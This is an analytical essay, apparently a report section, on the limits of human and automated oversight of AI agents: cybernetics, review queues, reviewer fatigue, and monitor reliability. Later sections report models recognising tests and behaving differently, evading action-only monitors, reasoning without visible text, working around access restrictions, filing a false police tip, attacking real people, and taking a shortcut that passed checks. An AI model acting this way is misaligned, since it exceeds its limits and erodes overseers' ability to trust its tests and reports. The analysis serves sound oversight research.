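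In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it. The disagreement is largely about how hard the safety problem is, since a short delay helps little if the solution is many years away.

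Another dispute concerns who should set the pace of AI development. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asks whether the industry should regulate itself, and points out that Amodei's company was ahead in the race it proposed to slow. Karpf was responding to the September essay, which Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had welcomed. The November proposals partly answer the objection because they would put limits into law, although a leading company would still have helped to write those limits. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

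## Do the mathematical limits on regulators apply to human overseers?

The CASE framework requires people and their tools to handle at least as much variety as their agents produce. This requirement comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, animals and organisations, and is the most formal support for the case against central oversight. But it holds only under a condition that something as simple as a stop button can break. Without such exceptions, five reviewers could never control 200 inventive agents. The limits on how fast overseers can work are harder to avoid.

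### Ashby's law

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out the law of requisite variety in 1956. It relates the disturbances that can upset a system, the regulator's possible responses, and the resulting outcomes. *Towards Quantum Cybernetics* (Girolami, Schmidt and Adesso, 2015) gives the example of a driver, who must brake when someone steps into the road and switch on the wipers when it rains. A driver with only one of those controls could not deal with both events.

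Variety is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different items in a set, so eight disturbances have a variety of 3 bits. The law is

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses).

Suppose the firm's agents can go wrong in 64 ways and its reviewers have four responses: dismiss the flag, reverse the action, rewrite the agent's instructions or stop the agent. The disturbances have 6 bits of variety and the responses have 2, so the outcomes must have at least 4 bits, or 16 different outcomes.

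This follows from counting if the same response to two different disturbances always produces different outcomes. With four responses available, at most four disturbances can then lead to the same outcome, so 64 disturbances must lead to at least 16 outcomes. The reviewers would need 64 responses to bring every case to a single outcome.

The number of outcomes doesn't measure harm. All 16 might be acceptable, and a regulator that always produced the same disaster would have an outcome variety of zero. Girolami and colleagues therefore recommend judging a regulator by a cost function suited to its task.

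The responses also have to fit the cases. A version of the law for random events replaces V(responses) with the information that the chosen response carries about the disturbance. If all 64 faults are equally likely and reviewers pick among their four responses at random, that information is zero and the outcomes keep all 6 bits of variety.

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, so their answers supply at most 0.19 bits of information per prompt, compared with at most 1 bit from someone who says yes and no equally often. This low figure doesn't by itself show weak regulation, because users who sorted the prompts perfectly would also supply only 0.19 bits per prompt if 97% of the prompts were safe.

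A regulator also has to receive the information it needs. Adams, Hitefield and colleagues (2013), in *Application of Cybernetics and Control Theory for a New Paradigm in Cybersecurity*, summarise Ashby's conclusion that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, make a similar point about AI agents, whose control depends on whichever is smaller, the range of actions they can take or the range of situations they can tell apart. By the same reasoning, a reviewer with 64 possible responses could make little use of them if the monitor had only four labels for faults.

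### When one response covers many cases

A stop button does not meet the condition behind the minimum of 16 outcomes, because it turns many different faults into the same outcome, a halted agent. If each of the four responses can bring four disturbances to the same outcome, the minimum falls from 16 to four. If each can do this for 16, the minimum falls to one, which places no limit on the regulator.

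Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* makes a related correction by subtracting a further term for buffering, which reduces variety without an active response. It rejects the popular version of the law, in which a controller always needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. A bacterium, for example, has only two actions, moving randomly at a higher or lower rate, yet it finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment.

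*Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (2014) states a strong form of the popular version, that an efficient controller must be at least as complex as the system it controls. An off switch is much simpler than the machine it stops, so this cannot be true of every kind of control. It is more plausible if the overseer wants the machine to keep doing useful work. A firm that halted an agent at every flag would get very uniform outcomes, but the interruptions would frustrate its customers. To fix each fault while the agent keeps working, reviewers need different responses to different faults, such as a duplicate invoice and a forged one.

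Many differences between faults also do not matter. *From Big Data To Important Information* (2016) points out that Ashby's proof assumes every state of the environment needs a different response, although a large system can ignore a microscopic change. It adds that some forces may be too large for any response to counter. The firm's 64 faults might therefore need only five responses, or might include one that no reviewer could fix. *Special Operations Forces* (2016) likewise concludes that Ashby's law alone cannot explain how an organism copes with stresses of very different sizes.

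Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, applies the law to AI oversight with suitable caution. An audit examines a system at one point in time, while a fleet of agents keeps choosing new courses of action. Janssen calls this "an application, not an information-theoretic proof". A proof would have to count the disturbances and responses and show how many cases each response can cover.

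### Does an overseer need a model?

A second result comes from *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970), which argues that anyone who wants to regulate a system well has to make a model of it. Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful if it makes outcomes as predictable as possible. If a regulator's actions in the same situation sometimes lead to outcome A and sometimes to B, it could make outcomes more predictable by always producing whichever of the two is more common overall. The best regulator therefore gets a single outcome from each situation, and the simplest such regulator takes a single action in each. Its actions then depend only on the situation, a relation Conant and Ashby call a model.

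Conant and Ashby's title claims more than their proof establishes. They accept that some equally good regulators are not models, although these are needlessly complex. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that a regulator that merely copied its input would count as a model, and that the proof assumes the regulator can observe the system's exact state.

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) repairs the theorem by changing what "model" means. In this version, a regulator is good if there are starting states from which it keeps the system within an acceptable range indefinitely, as a thermostat might keep a room between 19°C and 25°C. An observer can then always interpret the regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them. But those beliefs may be trivial, and they depend partly on how the observer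 chooses to describe the regulator.

The theorem therefore does not require the five reviewers to understand how their agents work. They can limit losses with almost no model of an agent, by using a rule that cuts it off after it has spent £500. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) cites the theorem to support the claim that a decision-maker must have a good model of its environment. The theorem does not prove that claim, though it may be sensible advice for difficult decisions.

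Wentworth also shows that a regulator does need a substantial internal model if it must make the best possible decisions, receives information at different times, has reason to store as little of it as possible, and faces later choices that could make any part of it relevant. The reviewers are in a similar position. They may read an agent's log in the morning without knowing whether the afternoon's flag will concern a refund or a software change, and they cannot remember everything. But Wentworth's result applies only when decisions must be the best possible, and the firm may be satisfied with adequate ones.

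Conant and Ashby write that if a system's behaviour shifts slowly, the best regulator's model has to shift with it. This may be the most useful part of the original paper for open-ended systems. It agrees with the argument that approval of an open-ended system can expire, and it applies as much to a local reviewer as to a central one.

### Having a response and using it in time

Chin and colleagues distinguish what a regulator can do (its intrinsic variety) from what it will do in practice (its effective variety), and argue that Ashby's law concerns effective variety. A heater powerful enough for a blizzard will not keep a room warm if someone has capped its output, and a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year will fail however powerful the heater is.

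They also cite the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The car's system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but did not correctly classify her as a pedestrian or predict her path.

All five of the firm's reviewers can stop any agent, so their intrinsic variety is large. Their effective variety is smaller if they hesitate to halt an agent that a senior manager relies on, or if a dangerous flag is queued behind 100 harmless ones. Chin and colleagues warn that many small disturbances arriving together can overwhelm a system that could handle each one separately.

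### How a queue becomes brittle

Suppose each of the team's five reviewers can clear 30 flags an hour, so the team can clear 150. Suppose also that flags arrive at random, some take much longer to review than others, and the team works like one very fast reviewer. Queueing theory then gives the mean time from a flag's arrival to a decision as 1/(μ − λ) hours, where λ is the number of flags that arrive each hour and μ is the number the team can clear in an hour.

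| Flags arriving per hour | Mean time to clear | Mean number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 2 minutes | 4 |
| 144 | 10 minutes | 24 |
| 149 | 60 minutes | 149 |
| 150 | No steady state | Keeps growing |

Going from 120 to 144 flags an hour adds eight minutes to the average response time. The next five flags add 50 minutes, and with one more there is no stable average. This is brittleness in the strict sense, because a team could have a long record of two-minute decisions and then fail after a 25% increase in work. A manager would get little warning from past response times alone, but could see the limit coming by comparing arrivals with capacity.

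Treating the team as one fast reviewer makes little difference near the limit. With five people sharing a queue, the mean time is about 3 minutes at 120 flags an hour and 61 minutes at 149. The queue also takes time to build up. At 160 flags an hour, the backlog grows by ten an hour, reaching 80 by the end of an eight-hour day and, if the team never catches up, 400 after a five-day week. A new flag then waits about 2 hours 40 minutes. How much delay is acceptable depends on what the agent is doing. A wrong stock order might wait until the afternoon, but two minutes could be too long if an agent is emptying a bank account.

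Feedback can use up review capacity even without more new flags. Suppose 20% of reviewed items come back, perhaps because the correction did not work. Each new flag then needs 1.25 reviews on average, so 120 new flags an hour use all 150 reviews. Delays rise steeply near this limit. The mean time to settle a flag is 2 minutes if no items return, 4 minutes if 10% return and 40 minutes if 19% return.

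Hurrying can make this worse. If the reviewers worked 10% faster, they could complete 165 reviews an hour. But if their haste raised the share of returning items to 30%, 120 new flags would need about 171 reviews, more than the team could complete in that hour. The team would do better at its old speed with fewer mistakes.

### Corrections that arrive late

Even with a short queue, reviewers may correct a problem late, because it may have started long before anyone flagged it. Conant and Ashby distinguish regulators that respond to errors from those that respond to the causes of errors. When a cow's blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver generate more heat, but nerves in the skin can detect cold air and start the response before the blood temperature falls. A regulator that responds only to errors can never remove all the variation. The firm's reviewers are responding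 to errors when they learn about bad refunds from customers' complaints, whereas a classifier that checks a refund before payment can prevent the error.

Late correction can also create new errors. Let x be the gap between the refund agent's approval rate and the rate the firm's policy would produce, in percentage points. The gap grows by d points a day, and the reviewers correct it using figures that are T days old:

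dx/dt = d − k·x(t − T).

Here k is the strength of the correction. At k = 0.5 a day, the reviewers reduce the gap at a daily rate of half the size they see. The gap settles only if kT is less than π/2 (about 1.57).

With a delay of one day, kT is 0.5 and the correction works, so any swings die away within about a week. If the agent drifts by one point a day, a constant gap of two points remains, because at that gap the correction exactly offsets the drift.

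With a delay of four days, kT is 2 and the same correction makes the agent unstable. The reviewers keep correcting after the gap has closed, which makes the agent too strict. They see this four days late and then push too far the other way. Each full swing takes about 15 days and is nearly twice as large as the one before. A diligent overseer following a sensible rule can therefore cause the problem the rule was meant to solve.

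The reviewers could use a weaker correction. At k = 0.25, a four-day delay gives kT = 1, which is stable, but the constant gap doubles to four points. In one case, an OpenClaw agent's changes to its own instructions went unnoticed for two weeks. With that delay, k would have to stay below about 0.11 for the correction to be stable, and the gap would be at least nine points.

The equation describes repeated, proportional adjustment, so it does not apply to someone who finds and deletes a bad instruction or stops the agent. Reviewers could also record their past corrections and allow for those that have not yet shown up in the figures. This would amount to using a simple model of the agent, and would let them correct more strongly without overshooting. Real objectives may drift less smoothly than the equation assumes, as a later section discusses.

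### Ways round the limits

Suppose the firm's agents become busier and produce 180 flags an hour, but the five reviewers can still clear only 150. The firm can filter the flags, group them, delegate some, slow the agents or hire more reviewers.

Filtering out a third of the flags would bring arrivals back to 120 an hour. With 20,000 ordinary actions in an eight-hour day, the fast filter in auto mode's two-stage classifier would on its own send reviewers about 210 false alarms an hour, more than they could clear. The full system would send ten, but it missed 17% of Anthropic's set of dangerous actions, compared with 6.6% for the fast filter alone, so more dangerous actions would go through without reviewers seeing them.

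Grouping flags lets reviewers settle many with one decision. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, advises an observer overwhelmed by a large system to settle for partial knowledge that is sufficient for the purpose. An engineer designing a bridge, for example, treats a girder as one unit and ignores its atoms. If 60 of the firm's 180 hourly flags came in batches of ten identical cases, the reviewers could settle those 60 with six rulings, and their load would fall to 126 rulings an hour.

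But grouping discards information. Ashby shows that once two states are merged, no further simplification can separate them. If the monitor labels both late refunds and fraudulent refunds "refund anomaly", a reviewer who sees only the label cannot tell them apart. A wrong ruling also affects every case in the group.

The firm could delegate routine flags to department managers, which is the principle behind Beer's layers of management. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* recommends a similar hierarchy within an agent, which would choose from a small set of options and turn to the full set only when the small one proved insufficient. The agent would then not have to search every possible response each time.

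Chin and colleagues describe a trade-off in delegation between variety and alignment. A delivery company that gives its drivers more discretion lets them respond to more situations, but also gives them more ways to depart from the company's goals. Strict rules keep drivers closer to those goals but limit how they can respond. If the firm let managers rule on refunds, it would have to accept some differences between departments or spend time checking the managers' decisions.

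Slowing the agents by a fifth would cut the flags to 144 an hour. The firm could also restrict how much an agent may change at each step, as Sheth and colleagues propose. Adams and colleagues illustrate the effect of such a restriction with an example from Ashby's book. A sequence of ten numbers, each from 1 to 4, can take 1,048,576 forms, a variety of 20 bits. If neighbouring numbers may differ by no more than one, only 21,892 forms remain, or 14.4 bits. The rule removes about 98% of the sequences but still allows every number from 1 to 4. A similar limit on agents would leave an overseer far fewer histories to prepare for, but it would also prevent an agent from making a sudden large change when it needed to.

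Hiring two more reviewers would raise capacity to 210 reviews an hour and restore the margin of 30 spare reviews. Larger teams can safely run closer to full capacity, because waiting time depends on the number of spare reviews, not the percentage of capacity in use. However, the required team may grow faster than the number of agents. If flags grew in proportion to the number of pairs of agents, doubling the agents from 200 to 400 would raise flags from 120 to about 480 an hour. The firm would then need 17 reviewers instead of five to keep the same margin.

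### The missing premise about central overseers

Ashby's law, the queueing formula and the limit on delay apply to any regulator, and sometimes they favour a central one. If the firm's five reviewers worked separately, each with their own queue and a fifth of the 120 hourly flags, the mean time to clear a flag would rise from about 3 minutes to 10, because one reviewer could be idle while another had a backlog. To match the shared queue, each would have to work about 44% faster, which specialists might manage on familiar cases but probably not on new ones.

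Independent correction can also be unstable. Suppose four teams, unaware of one another, each notice the same drift one day late and apply a correction of strength 0.5. Their combined strength is 2, so kT is 2 and the swings grow, as they did for one team with a four-day delay. Someone has to coordinate the teams or reduce the strength of each correction.

Ashby's law also does not require separate regulators for separate problems. If three departments can each have any one of four faults at the same time, there are 64 combinations. Three local managers with four responses each can match them. A central office can too if it sends a separate order to each department, but not if it can issue only one of four orders to the whole firm.

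*A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* (2022) comes closer to an argument for local oversight. It extends Ashby's law to systems with several parts and shows that each part must match the variety of the part of the environment it deals with, even if the system as a whole matches the environment's total variety. A team with 64 responses will fail if the person handling refunds knows only how to correct payroll errors. But the firm could solve this by putting specialists in its central office.

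The mathematical limits count against central oversight only if local overseers can distinguish some faults, or act on them in time, when a central body cannot, and if this advantage outweighs what they lose by working apart. For example, a warehouse worker may see that a customer has returned an empty box, while the form sent to head office records only that a parcel arrived. The firm could add an "empty" checkbox to the form, but it cannot add one for every trick that nobody has thought of yet. Workers could send fuller descriptions, but these would take longer to read, and the reviewers' time is limited.

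The premise will hold for only some faults. A duplicate supplier who bills five departments for small amounts may look harmless to each local manager but be obvious to someone who sees all the payments. In that case, splitting the information would make it harder for overseers to tell a fault from normal business.

### What to measure

The firm would need hourly figures for new flags, completed reviews and returned items to find out whether the capacity limit applies. The number of new flags divided by the share of items that do not return gives the real workload. The firm could then add harmless test flags until performance changed. A slow rise in errors would be evidence against brittleness, while a sudden rise in waiting times or missed faults would be evidence for it.

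The firm would also have to measure the time from the start of a fault until an intervention takes effect, and compare it with the time before the damage becomes irreversible. Ordinary logs may not show this. Janssen points out that a log can record an action and the permission for it without recording whether a person had the authority and enough time to intervene. The firm would have to record both facts at the time of the action, because investigators may be unable to reconstruct them later.

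Variety is harder to count, but the firm could plant different kinds of fault in its logs and see whether reviewers chose the right response to each. Ashby's limit would be weak if one response worked for most of them, and strong if new kinds of fault regularly needed responses that the reviewers did not have. Janssen plans a related experiment in which panels of experts will judge the same cases from bare logs, logs that also trace where data came from, or records that add legal categories as well. It should show to what extent better records help people tell cases apart.

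To test the premise about central oversight, a firm could give the same faults to central reviewers, who would see only the usual reports, and to local staff, who would have their normal access to people and premises. The test should include faults that show up only across departments, and measure both accuracy and the time to a working correction. If local staff's advantage on local faults were larger than their disadvantage on cross-departmental ones, weighted by the damage each kind causes, the firm would have a reason to move authority out of the centre.

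## Do people and monitors keep catching problems?

A team can keep its review queue short and still let dangerous actions through. Its reviewers may have stopped looking closely, or the records they read may no longer show what the agents are doing. Either problem can grow while the workload stays the same, so a firm that measured only the number of flags and waiting times would not notice it.

### How watching affects the watcher

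In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". The more an automated system can do, the less practice its operator gets and the less they know about what it is doing. Yet the operator has to take over when something goes wrong, which is when skill and knowledge matter most. An airline pilot who rarely flies by hand may have to do so when the autopilot disconnects in a storm.

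Reviewers also miss problems for more ordinary reasons. The longer people watch for rare signals, the more of them they tend to miss (vigilance decline), and they miss even more when they rely too much on a machine's output (automation bias). A reviewer who has dismissed 200 harmless flags since the morning may dismiss a dangerous one out of habit, especially if the agent has attached a fluent explanation.

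Mitchell and colleagues apply this research to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who use an agent have to get a job done while judging a stream of permission requests. After enough requests, they stop paying attention to what they approve. Because the agent does the work, they also lose the skill to recognise bad work, and newcomers may never acquire it. Mitchell and colleagues fear that training on these approvals would favour confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which encourage even less scrutiny.

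Experienced developers overseeing a coding agent assumed that it would follow its plan and that its code was correct if it passed its tests. Other evidence is less direct, such as a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The argument implies that the same overseers get worse over months of supervising agents, and neither finding shows this.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. Better agents make fewer ordinary mistakes, which helps the overseer. But the remaining mistakes, to which Bainbridge's irony applies, will be rarer and probably stranger.

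The proposed remedies include enforced breaks, rotation between jobs, regular practice without AI, and asking reviewers to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. Firms can also test reviewers with planted errors, although Mitchell and colleagues warn that such tracking is a form of workplace surveillance. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers not benefit when an agent's work is approved. A firm could arrange most of these measures more easily for five full-time reviewers than for hundreds of employees who each supervise an agent alongside their own work, so human fatigue alone is not an argument against a central team.

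### Right answer, wrong method

An attentive reviewer can still miss a fault that doesn't show in the result. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh describe fieldwork at a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents do ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speeds and then average across the group. The agent instead used a single fly to represent the group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and was marked correct.

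The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer, which the lead researcher described as "numerically right but methodologically wrong". On another batch of flies, the same shortcut could have produced a badly wrong answer. An overseer who checked only results would therefore have missed the faulty method until it produced a wrong answer.

Checking the method takes much longer. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents answered one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a log of 7,230 words. The firm's reviewers clear 30 flags an hour, so they have two minutes for each. At 240 words a minute, they could read about 7% of such a log in that time.

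Passi and Singh therefore want developers to show overseers the few details that matter instead of everything. The lead researcher gave an example from a task in which an agent labelled when a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so a simple graph of their positions shows at a glance whether the analysis still makes sense. But some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame while the graph still looks normal.

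On this account, effective oversight requires people to know the system, observe its actions, control its behaviour and intervene in time. Passi and Singh observed that developers tend to provide the means to intervene, such as a pause button, but neglect the knowledge and observation a user needs to decide when to press it. An example from one laboratory can't establish how often agents take such shortcuts. But it does favour local expertise, because a biologist knows that a fly's legs should alternate and a central reviewer of 200 different agents probably doesn't.

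### Testers against a classifier

In August 2026, Anthropic published a direct comparison between people and the classifier that approves actions in Claude Code's auto mode. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers worked in a specially built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

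The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 that the testers approved, and that the testers stopped six that the classifier allowed. The remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
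| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding a tester to the classifier would have raised the number of commands stopped only from 937 to 943. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands the classifier allowed, but they stopped six. The commands that got past the classifier therefore seem to have been harder for people too. A familiar worry is that an AI model will share the blind spots of the model it checks, and these figures suggest that a human checker can too.

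The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change. This looks like declining vigilance, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Unless the vendor chose at random when to show that command, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

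Anthropic was testing its own product against people who had no code of their own to protect and no reason to expect an attack. Anthropic also does not report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in this comparison, and a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. These weaknesses probably do not explain a gap of 75 percentage points, but they make 13.6% a poor estimate of how an engineer guarding a live system would perform.

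Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But an AI model graded the harm, and the two groups may have been doing different work because users chose their own mode.

Each person in these comparisons was a local overseer, answering one agent's requests. The results are evidence against asking a person to approve every action, whether that person works centrally or locally. They are weaker evidence about a team like the firm's, whose reviewers see only what a monitor has flagged.

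### When almost every flag is false

Such a team faces the base-rate problem, which arises when what a monitor looks for is very rare. Suppose the firm grows until its agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 10 are dangerous. Its monitor detects 89% of the dangerous actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The reviewers then receive about 1,009 flags a day, made up of about nine dangerous actions and 1,000 false alarms, so only about one flag in 113 is real.

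A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but there are almost 10,000 harmless actions for every dangerous one. Better detection hardly helps the reviewers. A monitor that caught all ten dangerous actions would still send them 1,010 flags. Fewer false alarms make much more difference:

| False-alarm rate | Flags a day | Real | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,009 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 0.4% | 409 | 9 | 2.2% |
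| 0.1% | 109 | 9 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 19 | 9 | 47% |

If reviewers make the final decision on flagged actions, and they recognise danger only as often as Anthropic's testers did, they will stop about one of the nine dangerous ones. If the monitor's block stands unless someone makes a specific case for lifting it, most of the nine will stay blocked even when the reviewers are tired. However, up to 1,000 harmless actions a day will also be blocked.

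Planted errors can make the reviewers' work less monotonous. If the firm planted 50 a day in the case shown in the table's first row, about one flag in 18 would need action instead of one in 113. The reviewers would get more practice, and the firm would learn how many they miss.

In real searches, the problems can be even rarer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during security tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator, Anthropic staff found transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident.

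Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Reading those 9.2 million at two minutes each would have taken about 150 years of full-time work, which made the review impractical for people. But AI can also miss incidents. Anthropic's first search relied on AI agents and overlooked the transcripts containing the fourth incident, which was found while Anthropic was preparing records for an outsider.

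### Signals that could weaken

Both people and monitors need evidence of what an agent is doing. In *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, studied whether that evidence will last. The study drew on the research literature and on interviews with 25 experts from AI developers, government, universities and non-profit groups. It covered four sources of evidence: a model's internal activity, its chain of thought (the text in which it reasons before acting), its actions, and its messages to other agents.

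As UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* puts it in a summary of the report, current methods largely work on current systems. But the report also concludes that these methods depend on features that developers may change for other reasons. Chain of thought is currently the most informative signal because models often reason in readable text. Future models might reason in internal numbers that nobody can read, and agents might store their memories that way instead of as written notes.

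Taylor and colleagues identified more than twenty ways oversight could deteriorate. Monitoring only an agent's actions would still catch obviously harmful acts, but many acts are harmful only in some contexts. An agent that copies the firm's customer records may be making a backup or stealing them, and a monitor might be able to tell which by reading the agent's reasoning. The experts disagreed about whether hidden reasoning will replace readable reasoning, and about whether watching actions would be enough if a monitor could also block and undo them.

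Interviews cannot settle what future models will be like. But developers do not routinely measure many of the features that oversight depends on, so some of that oversight could disappear without anyone noticing.

By December, UK AISI had begun to measure these features. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tracked them in pre-release tests of new models and found that many were weakening, some faster than expected. One measure was how hard a problem a model could solve without writing down its reasoning. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could do this with mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six minutes.

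In a simulated test where the monitor had access only to the models' actions, recent models also evaded it more often than earlier models did. The monitor still caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complicated steps, and UK AISI continues to consider monitoring useful. These large changes happened quickly, so an overseer who last checked the monitor on older models could be relying on badly outdated results. Repeating the measurements for each new model will at least show the decline.

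### Tests that the model recognises

Testing before release depends on the model behaving the same way in tests as it will in use. UK AISI's December findings show that some models sometimes behaved differently depending on whether anyone was monitoring them. OpenAI has noticed a related pattern, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

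A test can become much weaker when the agent recognises it. Suppose the refund agent misbehaves in 2% of cases but always behaves well when it recognises a test. If it recognised none of 300 tests, it would have only a 0.2% chance of passing them all. If it recognised 90% of them, only the other 30 could reveal the misbehaviour, and its chance of passing all 300 would rise to 55%. Reviewers could not tell from a perfect score how many tests the agent had recognised.

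Anthropic has tried to measure whether Claude Mythos 5.2 recognises tests by using tools that interpret the model's internal activity and having a judge score the evidence. In 43% of the audit transcripts, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let this affect a choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic does not estimate how much this changed the model's behaviour or in which direction. Without that estimate, nobody can tell how much to discount a good audit result.

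A model can also mistake the real world for a test. During a UK AISI security test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. A reviewer who read only the model's reasoning would have found an innocent but wrong explanation.

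### Why a measure loses value under pressure

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. A firm makes a monitor's flags a target when it uses them to choose or train its agents.

Selection alone can cause the problem. Suppose the firm has 1,000 candidate versions of its agents, and 100 of them have a hidden fault. The monitor detects the fault in 89, and the firm discards those. Of the 911 versions left, 11 are faulty, so the share has fallen from 10% to 1.2%. This makes the firm much safer. But the monitor passed all 911, so it can't help anyone find the 11 faulty ones, and a manager who still expected it to catch 89% of faults would be wrong.

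Training adds to the pressure because it changes the agent instead of just choosing among existing versions. If the firm penalises flags, it rewards any change that reduces them, whether that change removes the fault or makes it less visible to that monitor.

The same reasoning applies when developers train on human approval and when firms test reviewers with planted errors. If reviewers learn what planted errors usually look like, they may catch those and miss real ones.

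The best protection is to keep some checks out of training and selection. When Apollo Research tested auto mode, it shared some successful attacks with Anthropic and held others back. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo then tested it on the withheld attacks. The classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Because Anthropic could not have tuned the classifier to these attacks, the improvement is more credible than a better score on the shared ones would have been.

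The five-reviewer firm has no such reserve, because it trains both its agents and its monitor on the reviewers' rulings. It could set aside a second monitor and a set of planted faults, and give them to someone who has no part in training. That would divide authority over testing but leave the power to stop agents in one place.

### A police tip that nobody noticed

Agents can escape notice without hiding anything. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes Claude models that ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data and web access. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the impact minimal. It attributes most of the cases to "persistence", its term for a model working around a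 restriction instead of stopping when it could not complete a task.

The best-known case began on 18 July, when Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police form for tips. The model submitted the form, writing that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description. The page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions banned logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out forms.

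Anthropic found the tip in its own logs on 28 September, 72 days after the event, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October, as Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) recounts, and called the delay unacceptable.

Luckily, the tip had gone to spam, so no detective wasted time on it. But the spam filter, an independent safeguard, also kept the police from giving Anthropic a warning that could have prompted a correction.

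For 72 days, Anthropic had centralised information, in the sense that it held the log, but nobody acted on it. A person who read the entry would probably have recognised the problem at once, so the case is weak evidence that agents have become too sophisticated to oversee. It does show that a well-resourced developer can record an obvious fault and not find it for more than two months, which is far too late for anything that cannot be undone.

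Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it had repaired its monitoring and could confirm that the monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these".

### Monitors that look inside

Monitoring is also getting better in some respects. One approach is to read a model's internal activity rather than what it writes, so the monitoring does not depend on the model giving an honest account of itself. The simplest tool is a linear probe. Researchers record the model's activity on labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests, and find a weighted sum of the recorded values that separates the two groups. They can then calculate that sum while the model works and raise a flag when it crosses a threshold, which takes little computation.

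Taylor and colleagues reported in May that developers were starting to use simple probes in live products, and that more advanced methods were helping with audits but were not ready for broad use where safety depended on them. Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 shows the value of these tools, which looked for signs that the model suspected a test whether or not it said so. But probes are also subject to Goodhart's law if developers train a model not to trigger them.

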